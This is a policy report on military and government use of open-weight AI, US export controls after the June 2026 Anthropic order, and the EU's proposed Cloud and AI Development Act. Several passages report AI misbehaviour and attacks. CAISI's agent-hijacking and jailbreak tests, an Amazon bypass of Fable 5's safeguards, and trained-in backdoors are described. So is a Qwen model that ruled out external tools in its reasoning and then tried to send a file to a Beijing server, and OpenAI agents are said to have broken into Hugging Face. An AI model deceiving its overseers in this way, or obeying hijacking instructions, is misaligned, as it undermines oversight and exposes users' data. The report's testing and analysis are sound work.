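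Meta named Lockheed Martin and Palantir among the companies working with Llama, and Scale AI, a contractor that prepares training data, announced Defense Llama, a version it had fine-tuned on military doctrine. In May 2026, the Pentagon made agreements for classified networks with companies including Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, and Reflection, a startup that set out to build them. These announcements show that the companies allow military use and want to sell to the military, but not how many units use the models or whether anyone relies on them in operations.

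The same caution applies abroad. The French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement in January 2026 with Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models, but such an agreement can cover closed models too. AI Singapore, a government-funded program, has gone further and built versions of its Southeast Asian language model on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. At a conference in China in November, ministers from 20 countries, including Kazakhstan and South Africa, agreed to deepen open-source collaboration, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. That diplomatic statement is little evidence of which models their ministries run.

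Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from institutions under the People's Liberation Army, had used an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to build ChatBIT, a tool for military questions. Meta said the use was unauthorized, but it could not take the model back, and a license does little to restrain a foreign military that the developer can't sue.

In the United States, CAISI has downloaded and run Chinese models, but only to test them. The House committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use was hard to trace. Their detailed evidence came from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. That evidence does not show that federal agencies have built important systems on such models.

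### The cost in capability

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, which combines many tests, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, so open models had not been catching up on this measure.

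Other estimates of the lag are longer. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier after testing it in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. Public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, according to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. Developers can train toward tests they have seen, and private tests make that harder.

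The gap in hacking ability matters most to a military buyer. The British government's testing body, UK AISI, measured it at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 5, and Colville reported that it came within three percentage points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important cyber benchmark. The October estimate may therefore be out of date, though one benchmark can't settle how close the two models are in practice.

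A four-month lag is too long for Hegseth's 30-day target, but the loss in practice could be smaller. If a closed model takes six months to reach a classified network, and an open model that trails the frontier by four months takes one, the open model will be five months behind the frontier when it arrives and the closed model six. Open-weight models still need security approval, but the military doesn't have to wait for a developer to prepare a special version.

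An older model is probably good enough for sorting maintenance records, but in cyber defense, an attacker with a newer model might find weaknesses that the defender's model misses. An open-weight model also gives a military no lead over its opponents, who can download the same model and test it until they find requests that make it misbehave.

The lag is worse for a government that won't use Chinese models. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model from August 2025, at 140.8, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, at 151.6. The House committees concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with China's on both price and performance. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying services developed with them, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI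 model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. The Canadian developer Cohere has asked governments to clarify whether such restrictions cover models running on government computers.

### US tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow the attacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests,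 compared with 8% for the American models.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI is part of his department, which has an interest in that conclusion. CAISI's later findings were more mixed, which makes them easier to trust.

For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the weights itself and did not use Z.ai's service. It reproduced two of the developer's published results to check its setup. On the capability tests it switched off the separate safeguards around the American models, so the scores compare what the models can do, and the public versions may refuse some of these tasks. The scores are percentages:

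| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| FrontierScience: olympiad science problems | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: expert science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

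GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models at answering science questions but fell far behind them on long technical work. Describing its lag as a single number of months hides that difference, so an agency would do better to test a model on the agency's own tasks.

GLM-5.2 did better on security than DeepSeek had. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI's software generated new attacks designed for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. A military cyber unit might like that result, but a hospital worried about criminals would not.

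*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered fewer tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result indicates a threat to small, poorly protected organizations more than to military ones.

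### Behavior trained in before release

Publishing the weights doesn't reveal what the developer trained into them. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular phrase or date. Anthropic researchers demonstrated this in 2024 with a model that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

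Cohere raised a similar suspicion about a real product in October 2026. It asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model running on Cohere's own isolated machines, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model ruled out using external tools in its written reasoning, but then tried to send a short test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. Cohere saw this behavior in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week could produce up to 100 attempts.

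Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, did not claim to know whether the behavior was deliberate. An accident is plausible, since a model trained in environments that stored files on Alibaba's cloud could learn to save files there. Other security companies reproduced the behavior, and one of them, Zenity Labs, found no clear trigger that would suggest a planted backdoor. Colville reported that none of these companies ruled out a backdoor, but each thought an accident more likely.

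An air-gapped network stops this kind of leak whatever the cause. It does not stop a model from writing slightly weak code or leaving certain facts out of an intelligence summary, because neither needs a connection. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did, and every copy would have the same bias. Retraining might reduce it if engineers knew what to look for.

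Uren thought the House committees were vague about these dangers, since any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. He is right that the problem isn't limited to Chinese models, but a government has more reason to worry when the developer answers to a rival state, and it can't solve the problem by choosing open weights over closed ones.

### Nobody can recall a released model

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once Z.ai publishes the weights, it can't recall them or make users keep those safeguards. UK AISI called the resulting danger "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

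Defenders can also keep using an open-weight model once they have a copy. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts most published models, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Nobody could have withdrawn the model while Hugging Face was using it.

Once a model's weights are released, only whoever runs a copy can shut that copy down. A ministry can shut down the copies it knows about, but the House committees warned that people adapt and rename open-weight models and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. If a contractor did this, the ministry might hear of a dangerous fault in the original model without knowing that its own software contained that model.

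## How does the United States keep control over AI used by other governments?

American companies can shut off a model in an evening if it runs only on their servers, but nobody can take back an open-weight model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defense. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using either version, and the company switched both off for every customer.

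### The order of June 12

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter to Amodei. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he required an individual license before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The order also covered "deemed" exports, in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Anthropic therefore needed a license to give either model to a French engineer on a work visa in its offices, just as it did for a ministry in Paris.

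Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert said the department had never used that power, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic didn't comply.

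He seems to have used what trade lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that it needs a license for exports it could otherwise make without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explained that the department often sends these letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but that the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

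Two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress questioned the order on June 18. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked Lutnick what the factual basis was for the military intelligence risk and whether he had followed the public notice process that the law requires before the department identifies an emerging technology.

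A more basic legal doubt is whether remote access to a hosted model counts as an "export", since customers never receive the model itself. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover this kind of access. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the question remained unresolved.

### The reported bypass

Lutnick did not explain in his letter what had alarmed the government. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had claimed it could get around the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds after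 hearing the other company's claim.

That company was Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was testing a claim that supported its own case, but if its results are right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could easily find elsewhere.

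The government still had reason to worry, apart from those vulnerabilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so Anthropic could release Fable 5 to the public only because its safeguards blocked the model's dangerous abilities. A bypass within days of release might have meant worse ones would follow. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, and that a standard this strict would keep nearly all new models from being released to the public.

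### Why every customer lost access

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A company may know a user's email address and rough location, but it can't determine citizenship from either. Anthropic therefore cut off Americans as well.

The same difficulty may explain why Lutnick wrote such a broad order. If he had named only China and Russia, their intelligence services could have opened accounts through another country. But this doesn't explain why he didn't exempt allied governments, whose agencies could have proved who they were.

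British member of Parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Axios reported that the loss of the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

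The practical damage was probably limited, because few organizations could have come to depend on models that were three days old, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Foreign officials were more worried about what Washington had shown it could do. Lutnick made the decision and Anthropic turned off the models, so the government used the company's control over its models as a kill switch.

### How Washington reversed it

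Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day. On June 26, Lutnick let the company provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Quartz (2026) put the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, so Washington's order had apparently cut off parts of the US government too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

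The US government withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and customers began getting Fable 5 back the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with officials on future models. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

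Some foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 after the controls ended. Anthropic said on June 30 that it was coordinating with the government on when to extend access to more organizations at home and abroad. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product has good reason to agree to such a request, so Washington may not need a formal order next time.

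### Three legal powers

Export controls are one of three powers Washington can use over AI abroad. The Commerce Department can require a license based on the country, the use or the type of customer. The requirement can still apply after a product's first sale, so a company in Singapore may need American permission to send American chips to a third country. A license gives the buyer weak protection because the department may revoke it "in whole or in part, without notice".

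Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury can sanction particular people and organizations, making it illegal for American companies to do business with them. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft first told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. According to Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Microsoft corrected that testimony after reports that it had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose the service for the whole institution.

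The United States can require providers to disclose information while their service keeps running. The CLOUD Act lets US authorities order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in another country. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can make a provider secretly help with surveillance of foreigners abroad. Congress let that authority lapse in June, but collection under existing approvals continues into 2027.

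Encryption protects stored data from such an order if only the customer has the key, but it protects an AI service less well because a model has to read a request to answer it. Chavez noted that confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from the operator during processing, is closing this gap but is not yet a complete solution.

### Control follows American inputs

All three powers depend on some American company, product or technology, but not on the location of the data center. A government that moves its AI work onto its own soil may therefore remain exposed:

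| How a foreign government gets its AI | Can Washington stop the model? | Can Washington restrict the hardware? | Can Washington order a company to hand over the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an American developer's servers | Yes, by ordering the developer | Not needed | Yes |
| From an American cloud company's local data center | Yes, by ordering the cloud company or the developer | Yes | Yes, if the company can read the data |
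| From a local company that holds an American model's weights | It can stop updates and support, but has no direct way to reach the running copy | Yes, if the chips are American | Only if an American company can reach the data |
| From a non-American open-weight model on its own machines | No | Yes, if the chips are American | No company holds the data |

In the last two cases, a cutoff would take effect slowly. The model would keep running, but the government might be unable to replace failed processors or expand the system. Hardware restrictions can also limit who uses a data center, but these legal limits depend on enforcement, and American officials can't simply switch off a foreign operator's machines.

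### Conditions attached to chips

The latest conditions took effect on November 19, 2026, under a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Exporters of advanced AI chips now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will rent a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of computing power. Operators can't avoid it by dividing the work among linked sites. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting the chips remotely in third countries.

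If a data center later starts renting this much power to a restricted company, it needs American permission even for chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must keep records of how the data center checks its customers. If the operator refuses to share this information, the exporter is legally presumed to have known of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A foreign company that wants American chips may therefore have to show its supplier how it checks its customers.

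BIS also added license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department chose these countries because of the risk that buyers there would divert chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Recipients with an American parent company are exempt, but a party to the transaction must report it. In practice, the exemption favors data centers owned by American companies, which Washington can control most easily.

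Commerce used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) said the new rule appeared to expand the department's authority. It also noted that BIS had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A court might accept the rule as a condition on the chips, which are certainly exports. The June order would be harder to defend that way, because it restricted access to a model, not the sale of hardware.

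In the same rule, BIS formally repealed the Biden administration's general control on the weights of advanced models, which it had already said it would not enforce. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) listed the repeal among the main changes. That control no longer restricts foreign governments, but the June order shows that Commerce can impose a new restriction by letter, without warning customers.

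Most of these conditions rely on paperwork. A government that wanted firmer control could require chips to report their location, which would help it find smuggled ones, or keep a contractual right to remove equipment if the buyer broke the terms. Both measures would reduce the buyer's independence, because a location check needs a communication channel out of the data center, and the removal right would give an outsider a say over machines that a ministry might be using for essential work.

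### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates wants to become a center for AI and needs American chips to do it. In 2024, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, agreed to governance terms. The two governments later set their own terms through the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Chavez reported that these include security standards, audits and joint oversight, mostly to stop American technology from reaching others.

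In return, the Trump administration promised continued access to chips as long as the Emirates kept to the security terms. Officials called the promise "ironclad" after a meeting in spring 2026. Washington then made it easier for the country to buy AI chips (Varghese, *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*). In November, BIS reimposed a license requirement on the Emirates but exempted transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

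The two steps are compatible if the preapproved companies include the ones that matter to the Emirates. But Washington approves the companies, so it also decides who may operate the Emirates' largest AI sites without applying for a license. The Emirates accepted supervision to get a reliable supply, and the promise of that supply is still not law. The next administration could drop it, although breaking such a public promise would damage its credibility with other buyers.

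### The American AI Exports Program

Washington also uses incentives. The American AI Exports Program gives diplomatic and financial support to groups of companies that sell packages of American AI technology abroad. The government markets these packages partly as a way for countries to gain more control over their own AI.

Buying a package of American technology can give a country more control over where the data center stands, who works there and who holds the encryption keys. But Washington keeps all three of its powers, and a country that buys every part from American companies has fewer ways to keep its AI running after a cutoff than one that mixes suppliers.

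Chavez thinks the program could address this if Washington wrote limits on its own powers into each deal. Washington would cut off a trusted partner only for listed reasons, such as sanctions evasion or the theft of model weights. It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and it would keep AI running for essential public services, such as health care, during a cutoff. The companies would have to let customers hold their own keys and move their work elsewhere. These terms are his proposal, not the program's current terms.

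The United States has limited itself in a similar way before. It once deliberately made the civilian signal of its GPS satellites less accurate. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do this. Nobody can build a hosted AI model that its host is unable to shut off.

### Washington's reasons

Officials most often justify these controls by citing the risk of diversion. A chip sold to an ally can end up doing work for a Chinese company, and a buyer's promise doesn't prevent that unless someone checks. The November rule addresses this danger well because it depends on who uses the computing power and leaves most other customers alone.

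Concern about misuse better explains the June order. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. A government may have secret information about who is trying to get such a model, and a developer earns money by releasing it. These are good reasons to let a state block a release, and Anthropic agrees that governments should have that power, under a fair and transparent process set by law. It objected that Lutnick had acted on verbal evidence of a minor flaw.

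Other countries' dependence on American chips and models also gives Washington leverage over whom they work with and helps keep them away from Chinese technology. Officials rarely cite this as a reason for cutoffs. Using the leverage openly weakens it. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that acting alone might give the United States more influence for a while but lead its allies to depend less on American AI. European officials were already working on laws to reduce that dependence when Lutnick sent his letter.

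### The control Washington rejects at home

In June 2026, Trump told defense and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system their missions depend on. That same month, his commerce secretary made a company disable its models for foreign governments. Axios noted that the administration had labeled Anthropic too dangerous for the Pentagon and its models too dangerous for foreigners.

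The US government's best answer is the argument the Pentagon's supporters made in the dispute with Anthropic, that elected leaders, unlike company executives, answer to the public. Congress wrote the export law, and members of both parties could demand an explanation from Lutnick within a week. On this view, Trump was consistent because he put elected officials in charge both times.

That answer works only for Americans. A British patient can't vote for the president or the leaders of Anthropic, so neither is accountable to her. The accountability argument that favors the Pentagon over Anthropic would also favor the British government over Washington in decisions about British hospitals.

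A foreign government may have more protection against a company than against the United States. It negotiates a contract with the company, so it knows the restrictions in advance and can sue if the company breaks the terms. If it dislikes one company's rules, it can choose another supplier. A US export order overrides the contract, can arrive without warning and can cover every American supplier at once. Lutnick stopped foreigners from using two models for any purpose, which was a broader restriction than the two uses of Claude that Anthropic wanted to deny the Pentagon.

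Companies can also act without a government order. Chavez gave the example of SpaceX, which limited how Ukraine could use its Starlink satellite service. A foreign government with an American supplier has to consider both the company's decisions and Washington's, while the Pentagon can at least use the law to its advantage.

Governments commonly protect their own freedom of action and restrict that of others, so the American position isn't incoherent. But it makes it harder to persuade foreign buyers to accept a dependence the Pentagon calls unacceptable for itself. Washington's method also relies on companies being able to turn off a deployed model, which Trump's order forbids in military systems. Lutnick could withdraw Fable 5 worldwide in one evening only because Anthropic and its cloud partners could still turn it off. If American developers gave foreign governments the terms the Pentagon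 demands, with weights on closed networks and no outside access, Washington could block new versions but couldn't withdraw the copies those governments already had.

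## Why do European governments want AI that Washington cannot cut off?

On June 3, 2026, nine days before Lutnick's order to Anthropic, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed a law to make governments less dependent on foreign cloud and AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. According to the Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

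At the same press conference, Virkkunen named the CLOUD Act as a reason American companies would struggle to meet the strictest of the new rules. Chavez pointed out that she was combining two separate American powers. A kill switch stops a service, while the CLOUD Act makes a company hand over data and leaves the service running.

### Loss of service and access to data

A ministry that loses its AI model knows at once, because its work stops. If a foreign agency obtains the ministry's data through its supplier, the ministry may never find out, since American courts can order the supplier to keep quiet. The remedies differ too:

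| Remedy | Against loss of service | Against foreign access to data |
|---|---|---|
| Data center in Europe, run by an American company | Little | Little |
| Encryption keys that only the customer holds | None | Strong for stored data, weaker while a model is processing it |
| European company running American software | The service can continue for a time without updates | Strong, if the American company has no way in |
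| European company running European software | Strong, except for hardware | Strong against legal orders, weak against spying |
| Second supplier and a tested plan for moving | Shortens the outage | None |

Moving data to Europe is the most common remedy and one of the weakest. The US CLOUD Act also covers data in EU data centers, the University of Cologne concluded in an opinion for the German interior ministry, according to *Cloud* in the German outlet Digital Magazin. Microsoft disclosed in its latest transparency report, for the second half of 2025, that it gave the US government a European business customer's content. European ownership doesn't prevent all access either, because American intelligence agencies can tap foreign networks without a provider's help.

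American cloud companies have tried to reassure European customers about both dangers. Residents of the EU operate Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud. Microsoft has promised to challenge any order to suspend its European operations, and it keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to stop service. Chavez thinks these measures can slow a cutoff and make it harder to hide, but a sanctions order overrides any contract that promises to keep the service running.

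### The International Criminal Court's email

European fears about data go back at least to 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies used data held by American companies. The fear of losing access to American services became more concrete in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, had lost his Microsoft email account. Washington had sanctioned him over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

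Microsoft said publicly that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. That could be literally true even after the company corrected its testimony to the British Parliament, because the court kept its service. But if Microsoft threatened to cut off the whole court, as reported, the court had little choice but to disconnect Khan. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

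The case is good evidence that an American sanction on one person can put a whole institution's service at risk. It is weaker evidence that Washington would cut off a European government, since the sanction named an individual and everyone else at the court kept working.

The threat of a cutoff may also be enough to close a bank. In February 2026, the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. The next day, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its license and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalized the measure. The Swiss regulator had already acted against the bank, so the American proposal wasn't the only cause.

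The Commission treated Lutnick's June order as vindication, according to Mondaq, but the order is little evidence of whether the Commission had chosen the right remedy.

### The four assurance levels

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four levels and tell public bodies which ones they may buy. It would also cover AI systems that a provider hosts and operates remotely, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. A ministry that runs a model on its own machines is not buying a cloud service, so the rules would probably not apply to it.

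The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the tests. Mondaq and *Cloud* report the share of government work that the Commission expects at each level:

| Level | Expected share | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | The provider is established in the EU and keeps its infrastructure and customers' data there |
| 2 | 20% | Staff are in the EU too, and a foreign-controlled provider must prevent its home country from reading data, disrupting service or imposing sanctions through it |
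| 3 | 9% | No control from outside the EU, unless the Commission has approved the country, and staff are EU citizens |
| 4 | 1% | No control from outside the EU, with no exceptions, and no foreign control over how the software develops |

Providers assess themselves for level 1. From level 2 upward, they must pay for an independent audit and have it reviewed every year. According to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology news site, the auditors would examine every direct and indirect shareholder up to the ultimate owners.

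Each member state would have a year after the law takes effect to decide which of its activities help preserve public order and what level each one needs. It would have to consider how sensitive the data is and what would happen if the service stopped. Bodies doing this work, which includes defense, policing, energy and health, could buy only services at level 2 or above. Other public bodies would need at least level 1. The Commission could set a higher level if it thought a country had chosen one that was too low.

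An agency that had to change providers would get at most 12 months. That could be tight, since the Pentagon needed more than seven months to remove one company's models. A buyer could avoid the requirements if no suitable service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had failed, or if compliance would bring "disproportionate cost".

### Why an American company fails the upper levels alone

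A Dublin subsidiary of an American company would fail level 3 even if it hired only EU citizens and kept every file in Ireland, because its parent controls it. Better engineering can't change the result, since the test concerns the American government's power over the company.

The Commission could make an exception for a whole country. It would first have to find that the country:

- has an EU decision recognizing its protection of personal data as adequate;
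- has no power over the provider that conflicts with EU rules on access to other data;
- cannot make the provider disrupt service or apply sanctions that EU or national law doesn't accept;
- has no measures that impede the provider from supplying state-of-the-art technology;
- keeps its market open to European cloud services;
- gives European providers equivalent access to its public contracts.

The United States currently meets the first condition through a data agreement that is being challenged in EU courts. It would find it very hard to meet the third and fourth, because the president can order sanctions and the Commerce Department can block a model, as it did in June.

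Read strictly, the conditions could exclude close allies as well, since many countries can impose sanctions that the EU does not share. The Commission would therefore have to use some judgment. According to *Cloud*, the German news site netzpolitik.org thinks the exception could still let American companies in. Eurosmart (2026), which represents the digital security industry, wants the Commission to reassess approved countries regularly, because ownership and politics change.

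It is harder to judge whether an American-owned provider could qualify at level 2 than at level 3. The provider would have to show that it has "prevented" any possibility of disruption by a foreign state. No American company can lawfully ignore a sanctions order, so auditors who read "prevented" literally would have to reject them all. Auditors might instead accept a European subsidiary that could keep running if its parent had to withdraw. Which reading they choose matters a great deal commercially, because level 2 covers about a fifth of government work.

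The levels apply to the cloud provider, but the AI model may come from another company. At level 2, a European provider could host an American developer's model if the provider blocked any remote feature that could disrupt the service and had a plan for moving if the developer's government imposed restrictions. At level 4, no foreign company may control how a software component develops, which seems to rule out a model that only its American developer can retrain. The Commission took its definition of "software" as computer code from an earlier EU law. Weights are as hard to classify under this definition as under the Pentagon's data rules, so a provider could argue that the level 4 test doesn't apply to the model itself.

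### Parliament's draft

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must still agree on a text before the proposal can become law. Adoption is unlikely before 2027, according to Mondaq. On November 11, two members of Parliament, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report proposing changes, but it is not Parliament's final position, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

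Solier and van Lanschot want common assessments by accredited auditors because they fear providers would seek out the most lenient national authority. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, they would also replace each country's choice of levels with a fixed list of sectors. Private companies in sectors such as energy and banking would also have to assess their critical activities, but their other work would stay outside the rules.

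If the law takes effect in 2027, countries would finish their assessments in 2028, and some agencies could still be changing providers in 2029.

### France, Germany and the joint ventures

France already tests cloud providers for foreign control. The current version of SecNumCloud, a certification run by its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, requires providers to have their headquarters in the EU and limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24% each and 39% together. French law also requires state agencies to protect especially sensitive data from foreign authorities when they use commercial clouds. Germany's main cloud standard, C5, covers security and requires providers to disclose which jurisdictions they fall under, but it doesn't ban foreign ownership.

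Joint ventures let a European company sell American technology under these rules. Thales, a French defense group, controls S3NS, whose own staff run Google's cloud software in French data centers. S3NS received SecNumCloud certification in December 2025. The French companies Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu to do the same with Microsoft's software, and Delos, a subsidiary of the German company SAP, offers Microsoft's products to German public bodies. According to Mondaq, a joint venture with a European partner is the realistic way for an American provider to reach level 3.

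This arrangement protects data well, as long as the American partner has no access to the running system. Its protection against a cutoff would weaken over time. If Washington barred Google from supplying S3NS, the installed software would keep working, but S3NS would have to maintain it without Google's fixes. An export order would affect new AI models sooner, because it could block their delivery.

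Mistral offers European governments a model and a place to run it. Its January 2026 agreement with the French armed forces ministry covers the military and attached public bodies, such as the atomic energy commission. The ministry said the models would run on French infrastructure. Helsing, a German defense company, has worked with Mistral on military AI since early 2025. In November 2025, the French and German governments announced a plan with Mistral and SAP to bring AI into public administration, with a binding agreement due in 2026.

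Mistral protects France from Washington better than a joint venture does, because a European company trains the model and can supply the next version. In Germany, though, Mistral is also a foreign company. The Commission's proposal treats control by any EU country as safe, but European governments have interfered with each other's military supplies before. When Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia in 2018, it held up British and French weapons that contained German parts. Still, Germany can take disputes with France to EU institutions and courts, which it can't do with the United States.

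### What independence costs

The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, estimated that the proposal would cost €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the research.

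That estimate depends heavily on who has to comply. The think tank attributed €33.3 billion to public budgets and up to €80 billion to effects on private companies, which would have to redesign software they had built on global cloud platforms. The Commission's proposal would cover private companies only if the Commission later extended the rules to them. Parliament's draft would make some of the private costs more likely, but its limit to critical activities should keep them below the think tank's highest figure.

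The European Commission argued in its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) that the benefits outweigh the costs, because most of the costs are one-time and several benefits recur every year. The summary gives no figure for either.

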